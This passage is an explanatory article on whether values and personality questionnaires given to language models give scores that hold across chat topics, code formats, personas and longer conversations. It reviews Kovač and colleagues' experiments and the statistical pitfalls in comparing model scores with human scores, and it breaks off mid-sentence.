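# Do questionnaire results on language models' values and personality hold across contexts?

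## What do these questionnaires measure, and how does a language model take one?

A psychological questionnaire is a list of short statements or questions with a fixed set of answers. A respondent marks how well each statement fits, and a scoring key converts the answers into a score for each of a few values or personality traits. Since about 2022, researchers have also given these questionnaires to large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, which produce text by predicting what comes next. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues, 2023) lists several early examples. Miotto and colleagues gave a personality inventory and a scale of values to GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. Li and colleagues gave the same model two personality tests, one of them for "dark" traits such as narcissism. Such studies tend to conclude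 with a profile of the model, for example that it is agreeable or that it ranks benevolence above power.

A questionnaire profile describes the model in general, including how it will write essays, code and advice, but it is based on the options the model picked on one form with one set of instructions. To generalize from those answers, a researcher has to assume that they would be much the same in other contexts, where "context" means everything in the model's input apart from the questionnaire item itself. The researcher also has to assume that the answers reflect a trait, meaning a lasting tendency that appears across different situations and measures. Kovač and colleagues call taking this for granted the "LLM as individual" metaphor, and they dispute it with experiments that use unrelated text. How much those experiments can show depends in part on how well the questionnaires work on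 people.

### The three questionnaires

The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory holds that people across cultures recognise the same ten basic values. Schwartz sorts them into four groups:

- openness to change: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism
- self-enhancement: achievement, power
- conservation: security, conformity, tradition
- self-transcendence: benevolence, universalism

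Each item briefly describes a person. One of the conformity items, for example, describes someone who thinks people should follow the rules even when nobody is watching. The respondent marks how much that person is like them on a six-point scale from "not like me at all" to "very much like me", and the score for a value is the average over its items. Schwartz built the questionnaire to measure individuals' priorities and also to allow comparison between countries.

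One common version of the questionnaire has 40 items. The version that Schwartz (2023) proposed for the European Social Survey in *ESS core questionnaire human values* has 21, or about two per value. The numbering can also be reversed. The German research institute GESIS documents the European version as using 1 for "very much like me" and 6 for "not like me at all", so a low number indicates a strong value.

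The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a public collection of statements about behaviour and feelings, which the psychologist Lewis Goldberg set up as a free alternative to commercial personality tests. Researchers use it to assemble inventories that measure how people differ, most often on the Big Five traits: neuroticism, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness to experience. For extraversion, respondents might agree or disagree that they make friends easily. Because the IPIP is a pool of items, an IPIP score depends on which inventory and answer scale the researchers chose. Kovač and colleagues used Goldberg's public counterpart to the NEO-PI-R, a commercial inventory, with six answer options and a one-line instruction to mark agreement.

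The Values Survey Module (VSM) has a different purpose. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch researcher on culture, compared the answers that IBM employees in some 40 countries had given to a company survey between 1967 and 1972, and described national cultures by their positions on a few dimensions. There are now six:

- power distance: how far the less powerful expect and accept that power is unequal
- individualism, as against collectivism
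- masculinity, as against femininity: in Hofstede's usage, how sharply a society separates gender roles
- uncertainty avoidance
- long-term orientation, as against short-term
- indulgence, as against restraint

Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) has 24 content items, four for each dimension, and six questions about the respondent's sex, age, schooling, job and nationality. Many of the items concern work. In one, the respondent rates how important job security would be in an ideal job, from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5 ("of very little or no importance").

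### What a VSM score can mean for a single model

The conditions of use on the official *Values Survey Module* (VSM) page allow researchers to compare matched samples of respondents from two or more societies. Researchers may not use the VSM to compare individuals, occupations or organisations, or to study one country on its own, and the page adds that it "is not a personality questionnaire". A person can work out a personal score, but it mixes the influence of the culture they grew up in with their own character, and nobody can separate the two. In *VSM 2013 now also in Slovenian* (2018), Gert Jan Hofstede, Geert Hofstede's son and co-author, pleaded with readers to spread the message that the VSM is not for measuring individuals.

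"Matched" means alike in every measurable respect except nationality. Hofstede explained why matching matters in a 2013 note on replicating cross-national studies, using the example of a flawed study that had passed peer review. Two researchers had given an older VSM to 329 students from seven Arab societies at a university in the United Arab Emirates, and were surprised that the scores differed from those of Arab IBM employees from around 1970. Hofstede thought they should have expected this, because students and IBM staff differ in much besides nationality. He considered only the comparison among the seven student groups more or less sound. New samples, he wrote, usually reproduce the differences between countries but cannot be expected to reproduce the published scores.

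A language model is a sample of one, and no group of people matches it. Comparing its individualism score with the published score for the United States repeats the mistake made with the Arab students, this time with a respondent that has no nationality, job or age. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (Masoud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the VSM to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and had to fill in these details for them. It entered gender as "nongender" and age as not applicable, and it assumed that the model was American when the prompts were in English. The study did not read the raw scores as positions on Hofstede's scale. It had each model answer in three languages, or as a person from the United States, China or an Arab country, and checked only whether the three scores fell in the same order as the published country scores. This is closer to the VSM's intended use, but it tests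 how well a model imitates national differences rather than what the model itself values.

The arithmetic gives a further reason for care. The score on each dimension is

s = A(q1 − q2) + B(q3 − q4) + C

where the four q's are the answers to that dimension's items, A and B are fixed weights, and C is a constant that the researcher may choose. For individualism both weights are 35. Here q1 is the importance of job security, q2 that of time for personal life, q3 that of a job which family and friends respect, and q4 that of interesting work. Suppose a model answers 2, 2, 3 and 2, and C is 0. Then

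s = 35 × (2 − 2) + 35 × (3 − 2) = 35.

Now let one answer move by one step, so that personal time goes from "very important" (2) to "of utmost importance" (1):

s = 35 × (2 − 1) + 35 × (3 − 2) = 70.

The smallest possible change in one answer has doubled the model's score, moving it by 35 points. Most of the country scores in Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix* (2015) lie between 0 and 100, so this change covers about a third of that range. Changing the answer from one end of the scale to the other would move the score by 140 points. A model that answers each item once can score only in multiples of 35, from −280 to 280.

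A one-step change in one person's answer hardly matters in a human sample. The manual recommends at least about 50 respondents per country, and with 50, such a change moves the country's score by 0.7 points. Masoud and colleagues averaged five runs per model, so the same change in a single run moves the model's score by 7 points.

The constant C adds the same amount to every score, so it cancels out when a researcher compares two samples that share it. For the same reason, the level of a single score means nothing by itself. The weights also vary between papers. Kovač and colleagues give the second weight for power distance as 35, while Masoud and colleagues give it as 25, so identical answers would produce different scores.

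### Keying, reliability and validity

In most personality inventories, some items are forward-keyed, meaning that agreement counts towards the trait, and others are reverse-keyed, so agreement counts against it. "Makes friends easily" is forward-keyed for extraversion and "keeps in the background" is reverse-keyed. Before averaging, the scorer flips the reverse-keyed answers, so that on a six-point scale a 5 becomes a 2. Inventories mix the two kinds of item to catch response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale, or one labelled option, whatever the item says. Somebody who marks 5 throughout scores 5 out of 6 for extraversion if every item is forward-keyed, but 3.5, the midpoint of the scale, if half are reverse-keyed.

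Opposed items can also measure the bias directly. *SDI 46 one page form scoring*, the scoring sheet for a 46-item survey, sorts the items into 23 pairs and uses the 19 pairs with opposing content to build an index of indiscriminate agreement. Researchers can use similar pairs to estimate how much of a model's score comes from the trait and how much from indiscriminate agreement.

The VSM formula has this kind of balance built in, because two of the four answers enter with a minus sign. A model that answers 2 to every question therefore scores 0 on all six dimensions when C is 0. The PVQ has no reverse-keyed items. Schwartz's usual remedy is to subtract each respondent's average answer over the whole form, so that only the relative priorities remain. If a researcher skips that step, a respondent that tends to choose high ratings appears to value everything highly.

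Reliability is how consistent a measure is, across its items or across repetitions. Consistency across items is usually measured with Cronbach's alpha, which compares how much respondents vary on the total score with how much they vary on each item. If the people who score high on one item also score high on the others, alpha approaches 1. If the items are unrelated, alpha is near 0, and it can be negative when people who score high on some items score low on others. A common rule of thumb is that alpha should be at least 0.70.

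Cronbach's alpha can only be calculated from multiple sets of answers that vary. A model that answers each item once gives only one set, so researchers have to create the variation, for instance by giving the model many personas or many versions of the prompt. The resulting alpha reflects those prompts as much as it reflects the model.

Validity is whether a score means what researchers take it to mean. A questionnaire has *content validity* if its items cover the trait, and *structural validity* if the answers group together as the theory predicts. Researchers check this grouping with factor analysis, a statistical search for clusters among the items. A questionnaire has *convergent validity* if it agrees with other measures of the same trait, and *discriminant validity* if it does not also track traits it isn't meant to measure. *Criterion validity* is agreement with something outside the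 questionnaire, above all behaviour. It matters most for a language model because few people care about the model's questionnaire answers for their own sake.

Questionnaire results can easily be reliable without being valid. A model that gives the same reply to every item will look perfectly stable. Kovač and colleagues excluded such models from their stability comparison because consistency is only meaningful if the model can do the task.

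The VSM's record in human samples is poor on both counts. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, gave three of its six scales to 22,863 people in 57 countries. Alpha, computed across countries, was 0.04 for individualism, 0.31 for indulgence and −0.71 for power distance. The country scores correlated with the published scores for the same dimensions at only 0.23, 0.28 and 0.17, well below the 0.60 the researchers had set as adequate. Hofstede had answered earlier findings of this kind by blaming poorly matched samples and arguing that scores of proven validity must also be reliable. To test the sampling explanation, Gerlach and Eriksson repeated the alpha analysis on a more uniform group, 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28, and alpha stayed far below 0.70. Their samples also reproduced country differences on a separate measure of values reasonably well, with a correlation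 of 0.65, so bad sampling is unlikely to explain the results. When a language model's VSM scores are unstable, the VSM itself may be partly responsible.

### Putting the questionnaire to a model

The researcher first writes an instruction, usually the original one with small changes. For example, the PVQ tells people to put an X in a box, and Kovač and colleagues changed this to selecting an option. The researcher then adds the item, the lettered answers (A to F for a six-point scale), and a cue such as "Answer:". Any other context, such as a persona or an earlier conversation, usually goes before the instruction.

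Researchers read the answer in one of two main ways. They let the model write and look for the letter in its text, or they use the model's probabilities. A language model works in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. For the second method, the researcher compares the probabilities of A, B, C and so on directly after the cue and picks the most probable letter. Kovač and colleagues chose among the permitted answers this way, a procedure called greedy decoding.

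The choice of method matters when a model would decline to answer. Masoud and colleagues asked a version of Llama 2 how proud it was of its nationality. It gave no answer for the Arab countries or China and answered "not very proud" for the United States. Researchers who read the model's written text can see such a refusal and must decide how to count it. Comparing only the probabilities of the answer letters always produces an answer, because one letter is always the most probable, even if the model would have declined in writing.

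The researcher also decides whether the model sees its earlier answers. Kovač and colleagues asked every item in a fresh conversation, so that no answer could influence the next. A researcher can instead ask all the items in one conversation, as on a paper form, but the model can then be consistent by repeating itself. A high alpha from a single conversation is therefore weaker evidence of a trait than the same alpha from separate conversations.

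Finally, the order of the options can affect the scores, because models can favour a letter or a place in the list. Kovač and colleagues therefore ran each questionnaire 50 times with the answers in random order, a sample of the 720 possible orders for six options. This gives 50 scores for each value, and researchers usually report the mean.

Some of these procedures also work with people, who can read an altered instruction or answer items in sequence, but much of the rest has no human equivalent. Researchers cannot erase a person's memory after each item, have the same person complete the form 50 times with no memory of earlier attempts, or measure how close they came to choosing a different answer. Survey researchers do sometimes vary the order of answers between people, but most people would take an agreement scale in scrambled order for a misprint. Models also have settings such as temperature,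 which controls how random the choice of each token is. Masoud and colleagues varied temperature and a related setting on GPT-3.5 and found that the cultural scores changed considerably. A published score therefore depends on the procedure as well as the model, and two papers that both report "the PVQ" may have administered it in rather different ways.

### Three ways for scores to be stable

Psychologists who study values over time distinguish three kinds of stability, and the same answers can be stable in one way but not in another. The table gives invented scores for three models on three values, on a six-point scale where higher means more important. Each arrow runs from the score in one context, such as with no preceding text, to the score in another, such as after a conversation about chess.

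| | Benevolence | Achievement | Tradition | Ipsative stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 6 → 5 | 2 → 4 | 4 → 3 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 5 → 4 | 3 → 3 | 1 → 2 | 1.00 |
| Model C | 4 → 3 | 4 → 2 | 1 → 4 | −0.87 |
| Mean-level change | −1 | 0 | +1 | |
| Rank-order stability | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 | |

*Mean-level change* is how far the average score on one value moves between contexts. The average for benevolence drops by a point, while the average for achievement stays the same. *Rank-order stability* is whether the respondents keep the same order on one value, given as a correlation between the two columns of scores. The order A, B, C stays the same on benevolence but reverses on achievement, which the unchanged average doesn't show. *Ipsative stability* is how far one respondent, shown in one row, keeps the same priorities in the two contexts, also given as a correlation. Model B keeps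 its priorities in the same order although two of its three scores changed. Model C ranks tradition last before the chess conversation and first after it.

The kind of stability that matters depends on the claim. A benchmark that ranks models by benevolence depends on rank-order stability, and the claim that a certain model cares more about benevolence than power depends on ipsative stability. A developer who wants to know whether a score stays above a fixed level needs to know how much the score changes, and neither kind of stability helps much with that.

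Researchers often express mean-level change as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores around them. In studies of people, that is the spread between persons. Kovač and colleagues mostly tested one model at a time and treated 50 shuffled versions of the form as participants, an analogy they acknowledge is imperfect. Scores may vary much less between shuffles than between people, in which case the same shift in points would yield a larger d. Their rank-order figures partly measure whether the shuffle that produced the highest benevolence score in one context does so again in the next, which has little to do with how models differ in their values. The ipsative figures are the most comparable to those from studies of people, because each compares one set of priorities across two contexts.

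Psychologists treat human scores as stable because the same people tend to give similar answers years apart. In one of the longitudinal studies that Kovač and colleagues collected, Vecchione and colleagues followed a group from age 20 to 28. Across the ten values, the average rank-order correlation was 0.66 and the average ipsative correlation was 0.59. The largest mean-level change was a rise in conformity, with a d of 0.53. Sundberg tested Swedish soldiers before and after six months in Afghanistan and found an average rank-order correlation of 0.82 and an average ipsative correlation of 0.75. The ipsative correlations for individual soldiers ranged from −0.47 to 0.98, so at least one soldier's priorities had partly reversed.

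All of these people filled in a questionnaire on both occasions under broadly similar conditions, so the studies show stability over time but are much weaker evidence of stability across contexts. Priming experiments, in which psychologists try to shift people's values just before testing them, test that more directly. Döring and Hillbrink showed adolescents a 33-minute film of nature and adventure that was meant to weaken conformity, among other things, and conformity fell by a d of 0.52. In an experiment by Arieli and colleagues, a text about how helpful most people are raised benevolence by a d of 0.53. Context therefore does affect human scores, by about half a standard deviation when researchers deliberately try to shift them.

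## Do scores change when the surrounding text has nothing to do with values?

In the priming experiments, psychologists chose a film and a text that they expected to change people's values. Kovač and colleagues instead changed the text around a language model's questionnaire in ways that had no evident connection to values, and looked for changes in the scores. They mainly tested gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, the March 2023 version of the model behind ChatGPT. It answered the PVQ, the VSM and the IPIP inventory by the procedure described above, one item at a time and with 50 shufflings of the options in each context. The researchers call a change in scores between these contexts an *unexpected perspective shift*, because they view a model as a "superposition of perspectives" rather than one individual.

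### Chats, code and music

In one experiment, each questionnaire item came as the user's next message after a short simulated chat. The five chats covered a chess game, a grammar correction, a question about the Battle of Hastings, a joke, and a poem that the user and the model wrote together. Their lengths varied a good deal. The chess chat was six moves long, while the history chat had several rounds of explanation and thanks.

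Another experiment kept the wording of the items but changed the text format. The model received each item as an ordinary chat message, Python code, C++ code, a file in TOML (a plain-text format for software settings) or a document in LaTeX (a typesetting language for scientific papers). The Python version stored the instruction and the item as text and the answers as a lookup table. The code stopped where the letter of an answer had to follow, and the model supplied it.

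In a third experiment, the researchers placed a Wikipedia paragraph about a music genre before the item. The genres were classical, gospel, heavy metal, hip-hop, jazz and reggae.

Kovač and colleagues compared the contexts using analysis of variance (ANOVA), which here tests whether average scores differ by more than the variation between the 50 shufflings would explain. Chat topic and text format each had a significant effect on all ten PVQ scores and all six VSM scores. The music paragraphs significantly changed every PVQ score except power, and every VSM score except power distance and masculinity. The Big Five scores from the IPIP inventory also changed, but the effects were weaker and some were not significant.

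A variation on the music experiment gave similar results. Instead of adding a paragraph, the researchers told the model it was an AI expert in one of the six genres. The gospel and classical experts scored higher on tradition, and the hip-hop expert scored higher on power and achievement.

A significant result in these tests means that the difference would probably reappear if someone reshuffled the options and kept the same text. Each topic had only one chat, so the result is not evidence that a different chess chat would have the same effect. The design also cannot separate the effect of the topic from that of other differences between the chats, such as length and tone.

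Some of the texts were also less neutral than they look. The poem is about dawn, birds, flowers and a river, and universalism in Schwartz's theory includes concern for nature. One PVQ item describes a man who thinks people should adapt to nature, not change it. The model's universalism score after the poem was at one extreme of the five chats, and the difference between the poem and the joke was the largest in that experiment. Schwartz's definition of tradition includes religious customs, and the tradition score after the gospel paragraph was at one extreme of the six genres. These results look rather like ordinary priming. The nature film that Döring and Hillbrink showed to adolescents also raised their universalism (d = 0.40).

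The joke chat has a different problem. At one point the simulated user thanks the model and adds, "As an AI chatbot, I don't have personal needs or tasks", presumably because a model wrote the user's side of the chat and didn't stay in the role. Right after this remark, the model being tested has to rate on the PVQ how much various people with needs and ambitions are "like you". The remark may well have affected the scores more than the joke did.

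### The comparison with people

Kovač and colleagues compared the PVQ results with the human studies described above. They concluded that the model's values changed far more than people's, even though the people had gone through years of development, a deployment to Afghanistan or a deliberate attempt to change their values. The table shows the extremes for each experiment. The last column gives the number of pairs of contexts whose average ipsative correlation was below 0.59, the lowest average in the human studies.

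| | Largest Cohen's d | Lowest ipsative correlation | Highest ipsative correlation | Pairs below 0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat topics | 4.33 (universalism, joke and poem) | 0.40 (grammar and joke) | 0.90 (grammar and poem) | 4 of 10 |
| Text formats | 5.86 (power, chat and C++) | 0.05 (chat and C++) | 0.86 (chat and TOML) | 7 of 10 |
| Music paragraphs | 2.89 (tradition, gospel and heavy metal) | 0.77 (gospel and heavy metal) | 0.92 (heavy metal and jazz) | 0 of 15 |
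| Human studies | 0.53 | 0.59 (eight years from age 20) | 0.83 (three months from age 10) | |

The value of d for the model's power score after a change of format is eleven times the largest for any human score, but the two are not directly comparable because they have different denominators. The human studies divide the shift by the spread across people, who differ a lot in how much they care about power. Kovač and colleagues divided it by the spread across the 50 shufflings, which mostly reflects how much the order of the options affects one model's answers.

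Suppose that the average score for power is 2.0 in one context and 2.5 in the other, on the six-point scale. If the shufflings have a spread of 0.1, then

d = 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

If the respondents are people with a spread of 1.0, then

d = 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5.

Both groups moved by the same half point, but the first result would be among the most striking in the model's table, while the second would be an ordinary priming effect.

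The figure of 5.86 is therefore a poor guide to how far the power score moved. No score on a six-point scale can move by more than 5 points, so the spread across shufflings must have been 0.85 points or less. If power moved by two points, for example, the spread was about 0.34. If the spread between people were one point, the same shift measured against it would give a d of 2.0, still nearly four times the largest human effect. The shift could therefore remain large after correcting the denominator, but the ratio of 5.86 to 0.53 is misleading because the two figures are measured against different kinds of spread.

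*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review of psychological research on language models, describes the same problem. It warns against treating many outputs from one model as independent participants, and notes that a manipulation could have a statistically significant effect on moral judgments even when all the answers lie within 0.3 points of each other on a seven-point scale.

Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, show how large the distortion can be. They took 14 experiments from Many Labs 2, a project that repeated published psychology studies with large human samples, and collected 1,000 sets of answers from each of four models. At the two lowest temperature settings, where the answers vary least, 12 effects had a d above 4.0, and the largest was 21.6. No effect in Many Labs 2 or the original studies had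 a d above 2.0. At higher temperatures the answers varied more, and the effects shrank in most of the experiments. A d above 4 is therefore unremarkable when a model's answers hardly vary.

The inflation persists in newer models. The current version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) uses Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model from Anthropic, to simulate the participants in five experiments. When the model had detailed information about each person, the simulated effects correlated with the real ones at over 0.9 but were typically about five times as large. The researchers attribute part of this inflation to too little variation among the simulated people within each condition.

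### What happened to the model's priorities

This problem affects the ipsative correlations less. For each of the 50 shufflings, Kovač and colleagues correlated the model's ten value scores in one context with its ten scores in the other, then averaged the correlations. A small spread between shufflings cannot inflate the result, because each correlation is calculated within a single shuffling. The human studies report the same kind of average, with one correlation per person.

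The effect of C++ is still large by this measure. The average correlation between chat and C++ was 0.05, so the values the model put first in chat barely predicted which it put first in C++. The highest correlation across the 50 shufflings was 0.50. For comparison, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues gave the PVQ to 270 people three times over eight years in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*. Three quarters of those people had a correlation above 0.45 between the first two occasions, which were four years apart.

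But most of the contexts changed the scores much less than that. Of the 35 pairs, 24 had an average correlation of 0.68 or more, which is higher than the human average over eight years. The other 11 were below 0.59, and all of them involved either the joke chat or one of the two programming languages. Correlations between chat topics ranged from 0.70 to 0.90 when the joke chat was excluded, and those between text formats ranged from 0.68 to 0.86 when Python and C++ were excluded.

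The order of values stayed largely the same across the music paragraphs. Even the lowest correlation, 0.77 between gospel and heavy metal, was slightly above the average of 0.75 for the Swedish soldiers before and after serving in Afghanistan. Eight of the 15 pairs correlated at 0.86 or higher, which is above the average of 0.83 that *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adolescence* reports over three months for the priorities of children followed from the age of ten.

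This milder result deserves as much attention as the one for C++, partly because it is hard to see from the other statistics. The music paragraphs shifted the model's scores but left its priorities roughly the same. They had significant effects on nine of the ten PVQ scores, and the d for tradition between gospel and heavy metal was 2.89. Anyone who saw only those figures would conclude that a paragraph about music had given the model new values. The shifts are still a problem for anyone who needs the tradition score to stay above some threshold, and that person would want them in points on the scale rather than as d.

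The ipsative comparison also has weaknesses. Averaging over 50 shufflings of one model removes some noise but still describes a single respondent, not 50 people. The human studies retested people on a different date rather than in a different context, and nobody seems to have given people the PVQ once on a normal form and once inside a program.

### Is a questionnaire inside C++ code a fair test?

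There is a good argument that changing the format is a fair test of whether scores are stable. The description of the person and the six possible answers are the same in every format, so if the answers reflect a lasting trait, the punctuation around them should not matter. Two versions of a test with equivalent content should give similar results, a property psychologists call parallel-forms reliability. *From Prompts to Constructs* treats a model's sensitivity to wording, option labels and layout as a failure of this reliability. Code is also a common input for language models, since people often use them for programming.

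However, the format may change the task as well as the presentation. In a chat, a user asks the model how much somebody is "like you", and the model replies. In the code versions, the same question is stored as text in a program, and the model has to complete a line of code. It isn't clear who "you" refers to there, or whether anybody is answering, so the model may fill in whatever a programmer might type as an example. If it did, its C++ answers don't measure its values, and comparing them with its chat answers shows only that the questionnaire doesn't work in code.

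The median correlation was 0.00 both between chat and C++ and between C++ and TOML, possibly because the C++ version often produced flat profiles, in which all ten values received the same score. A correlation with a flat profile is undefined, and in the project's public analysis code, Kovač's *Correlation calculation fix* sets it to 0, with a comment that it does so artificially. Flat C++ profiles can't have occurred in more than about half of the shufflings, because the median between C++ and Python would then have been 0 too, and it was 0.34.

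Kovač and colleagues measured how consistently the five formats kept the same order on each value from one shuffling to the next. The correlation was 0.83 for power but only 0.04 for benevolence, so the formats' order on benevolence was close to random. Yet benevolence differed between chat and C++ by a d of 4.00, and a gap that large should put those two formats in the same order in almost every shuffling.

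Both figures could be right if the researchers subtracted the average rating from each set of scores before calculating d, as Schwartz recommends, but not before calculating the correlations. In that case, the rating for benevolence may have stayed about the same in C++ while the ratings for other values moved towards it, so benevolence no longer stood out. This is a guess, and an error in one of the tables would explain the mismatch equally well. But it would fit with the median of zero, which also suggests that the model rated everything alike when the questions were presented as C++.

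If that is what happened, the result still counts against the questionnaire. But a correlation near zero could mean either that the model has one set of priorities in conversation and another in code, or that it expresses no priorities in code. Only the first would support the idea that C++ brings out a different perspective. The second would be closer to the failure that led Kovač and colleagues to exclude some models from their stability comparison, although here the same rule would have to apply to each format rather than to whole models.

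To help check whether the C++ template is a fair test, researchers could use it to ask questions with known answers, or tell the model to answer as someone who craves power. If the model chose the expected options, the format would be fair, and the shift in its own answers would need another explanation. If it didn't, the C++ scores should be discarded.

Unusual formatting alone did not cause the problem. In the TOML version, the items appeared as comments in a settings file, which is no more like a conversation than a Python script is, yet the model's priorities correlated at 0.86 with those in chat.

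Finally, these results don't show whether helping a developer with code would change the values a model expresses when it later gives advice. A questionnaire written in C++ differs from a conversation in which a developer asks a chatbot to fix a bug and then asks for career advice. The chat-topic experiment is closer to that situation, but none of its five topics was programming.

### Which model is the most stable?

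Kovač and colleagues repeated the text-format experiment with more models and compared six that had shown some ability to express requested values. These were the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5, two versions of Meta's LLaMA models that the company Upstage had trained further, a 30-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project, and the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr.

Mean-level change is the average absolute d across ten values and ten pairs of formats, so a low number means stable scores. The other two columns are average correlations, where a high number means stability. The best result in each column is in bold.

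| | Mean-level change (d) | Rank-order stability | Ipsative stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, March 2023 | 1.40 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | 0.95 | **0.50** | 0.24 |
| Upstage LLaMA 2 70B | 0.69 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| Upstage LLaMA 65B | 0.97 | 0.32 | **0.49** |
| OpenAssistant 30B | **0.38** | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.13 |

Which model is most stable depends on the kind of stability measured, and a different model comes first in each column. The measures disagree most clearly on Zephyr, which comes second on mean-level change but last on both correlations. The March version of GPT-3.5 is the least stable of the six by d, but it comes second on rank-order stability and third on ipsative stability. Between the March and June versions, GPT-3.5's average d improved from 1.40 to 0.95, while its ipsative correlation worsened from 0.40 to 0.24.

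The ranking of models by d has the same defect as the comparison with people. A model whose answers depend heavily on the order of the options has a large spread across shufflings, which makes its d small. OpenAssistant seems to be such a model. In separate PVQ runs, where the researchers told the models which values to express, the variance of OpenAssistant's scores across shufflings was roughly 4 to 11 times that of the March GPT-3.5, so its spread was about two to three times as large. If the same was true in the text-format experiment, dividing by that spread would account for much of the gap between 0.38 and 1.40, and OpenAssistant may have ranked first in the first column partly because its answers were noisy.

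The ipsative column gives a fairer ranking. In that column, none of the six models reached 0.59, the value for young adults over eight years. But two of the five formats were programming languages, and seven of the ten pairs included at least one of them. For the March GPT-3.5, those seven pairs averaged 0.26 and the other three averaged 0.74. With only prose formats, it would have had a very different score and might have ranked differently.

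All six models date from 2023, and only the March version of GPT-3.5 was tested in all three experiments and compared with people. For that model, the results show that a PVQ score from one context can't be treated as its score in general, although its order of priorities usually stayed similar after a change of topic or a paragraph about music. Kovač and colleagues left other changes, such as a different language or extra whitespace, to future work. Their follow-up, *Stick to your Role!* (2024), again tested changes of conversation topic and added tests of behaviour. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* examined stability in 25 open models, the largest with 685 billion parameters.

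## Do scores hold across conversations, personas, wordings and languages?

Whether a change in scores is a fault depends on its cause. A model told to play Gandalf should answer a values questionnaire differently from one told to play Sauron, but a model's answers should not change because the user has just asked for a joke or started a game of chess. *Stick to your Role!* bases its experiments on this distinction and tests 21 models, whereas the 2023 experiments mostly used one.

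### Five topics, with and without a character

The models came from six families: LLaMA 2, Mistral, Mixtral, Phi, Qwen and GPT-3.5. A second copy of each model played the user. The researchers wrote its opening message, such as "Tell me a joke" or the chess move "1. e4", and let the two copies exchange three messages. They then presented the PVQ items one at a time, as in the 2023 study, which used the same five chat topics.

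When given no persona, the most stable models ranked their values in a similar order across conversation topics. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct had an average ipsative correlation of 0.84 between topics, Qwen-72B had 0.73 and Zephyr 0.62, compared with 0.59 for the young adults whom Vecchione and colleagues followed for eight years. Other models were much less stable, such as LLaMA 2 70B at 0.17 and its chat version at 0.47. Every model fine-tuned for instructions or chat was more stable than its base version. The researchers warn that the comparison can't show that a model is as stable as a person, only that it is unstable if its values change more between topics than people's do over eight years.

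For the second test, each model played 60 characters from Tolkien's books and then 50 famous people, including Nelson Mandela, Marilyn Monroe and Joseph Stalin. The test measured rank-order stability, which is high if the same characters score as the most benevolent whatever the topic. Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct again did best, with 0.43 for the fictional characters and 0.50 for the real people. Qwen-72B reached 0.24 and 0.46. In humans, rank-order stability is 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28.

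These results are poor for a test that should be easy. Fictional characters such as hobbits and dark lords differ more in their values than the children in a class of ten-year-olds, and the more respondents differ, the harder it is to change their rank order. But the change of topic may not explain all of the instability. The model generated a new chat for every character, and the order of the answer options was random, so even two chess chats with the same character would not have produced identical scores. Correlating the scores from two chess chats per character would show how much of the instability is noise of this kind. The published averages compare only different topics, so they combine the noise with any effect of the topic.

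### Longer conversations make the characters more alike

The researchers also tested Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct in longer conversations in its Tolkien roles. Rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43, with little change beyond the 35th. Ipsative stability stayed high throughout. A further analysis confirmed that the characters drift towards one shared profile, which would explain both results. If sixty characters have nearly the same priorities, each can keep those priorities from topic to topic while small chance differences determine which of them scores highest on benevolence.

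A simple model gives an idea of how far they converged. Let V be the variance that comes from lasting differences between characters, and N the variance from everything else. The expected correlation between two contexts is then

r = V / (V + N), so V / N = r / (1 − r).

The ratio V / N is 0.72 when r = 0.42 and 0.19 when r = 0.16. If N stayed the same, V shrank to about a quarter of its size, and the typical distance between characters shrank to about half. If longer chats also made the answers noisier, the characters converged less than that.

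The low correlation in long chats therefore probably has a systematic cause, even though it looks like noise. The researchers suspect that training models to behave like an assistant would gradually make characters such as Sauron and Gandalf more alike. Here, the intended effect of the persona fades during the chat. A developer who checks a character's values at the start learns little about how they will differ from other characters' values forty messages later.

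A larger set of 14 topics gave similar averages, 0.33 for Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct and 0.22 for Mistral-7B-Instruct. Topics with longer opening messages tended to have lower correlations, so the length of the preceding text seems to matter as well as its subject.

### Coins, a lost bag and time for prayer

The same study checked whether behaviour was steadier than questionnaire answers. In the donation task, a Tolkien character chose how many coins, from 0 to 10, to give to each of 100 beggars of different fictional races. In the stealing task, the character found a bag with the owner's name on it and could keep it, hand it to a bartender or return it in person. In the religion task, one of the famous people planned a schedule, including how much time to give to religious practice.

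| | Highest rank-order stability | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 0.68 | Qwen-72B |
| Donation | 0.31 | Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct |
| Stealing | 0.16 | GPT-3.5, November 2023 |

The model families that were steadier on the PVQ were generally steadier here too, most visibly in the religion task. The researchers call that task the easiest, and one reason may be that its personas included Pope Francis, the Dalai Lama and Mother Teresa, whose names make the answer almost obvious. It is less obvious how an elf would treat an orc begging for coins, because Tolkien wrote much less about that.

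In the more stable models, characters with higher PVQ scores for universalism and benevolence donated more, and those with higher scores for power and achievement donated less, as expected. But the correlations were weak. Even for benevolence in Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the correlation was below 0.3, so the PVQ score accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in donations.

Part of this weakness must come from unstable measurement. Two noisy measures cannot be expected to correlate by more than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If the stability figures of 0.43 for the PVQ and 0.31 for donations serve as rough reliabilities, the ceiling is

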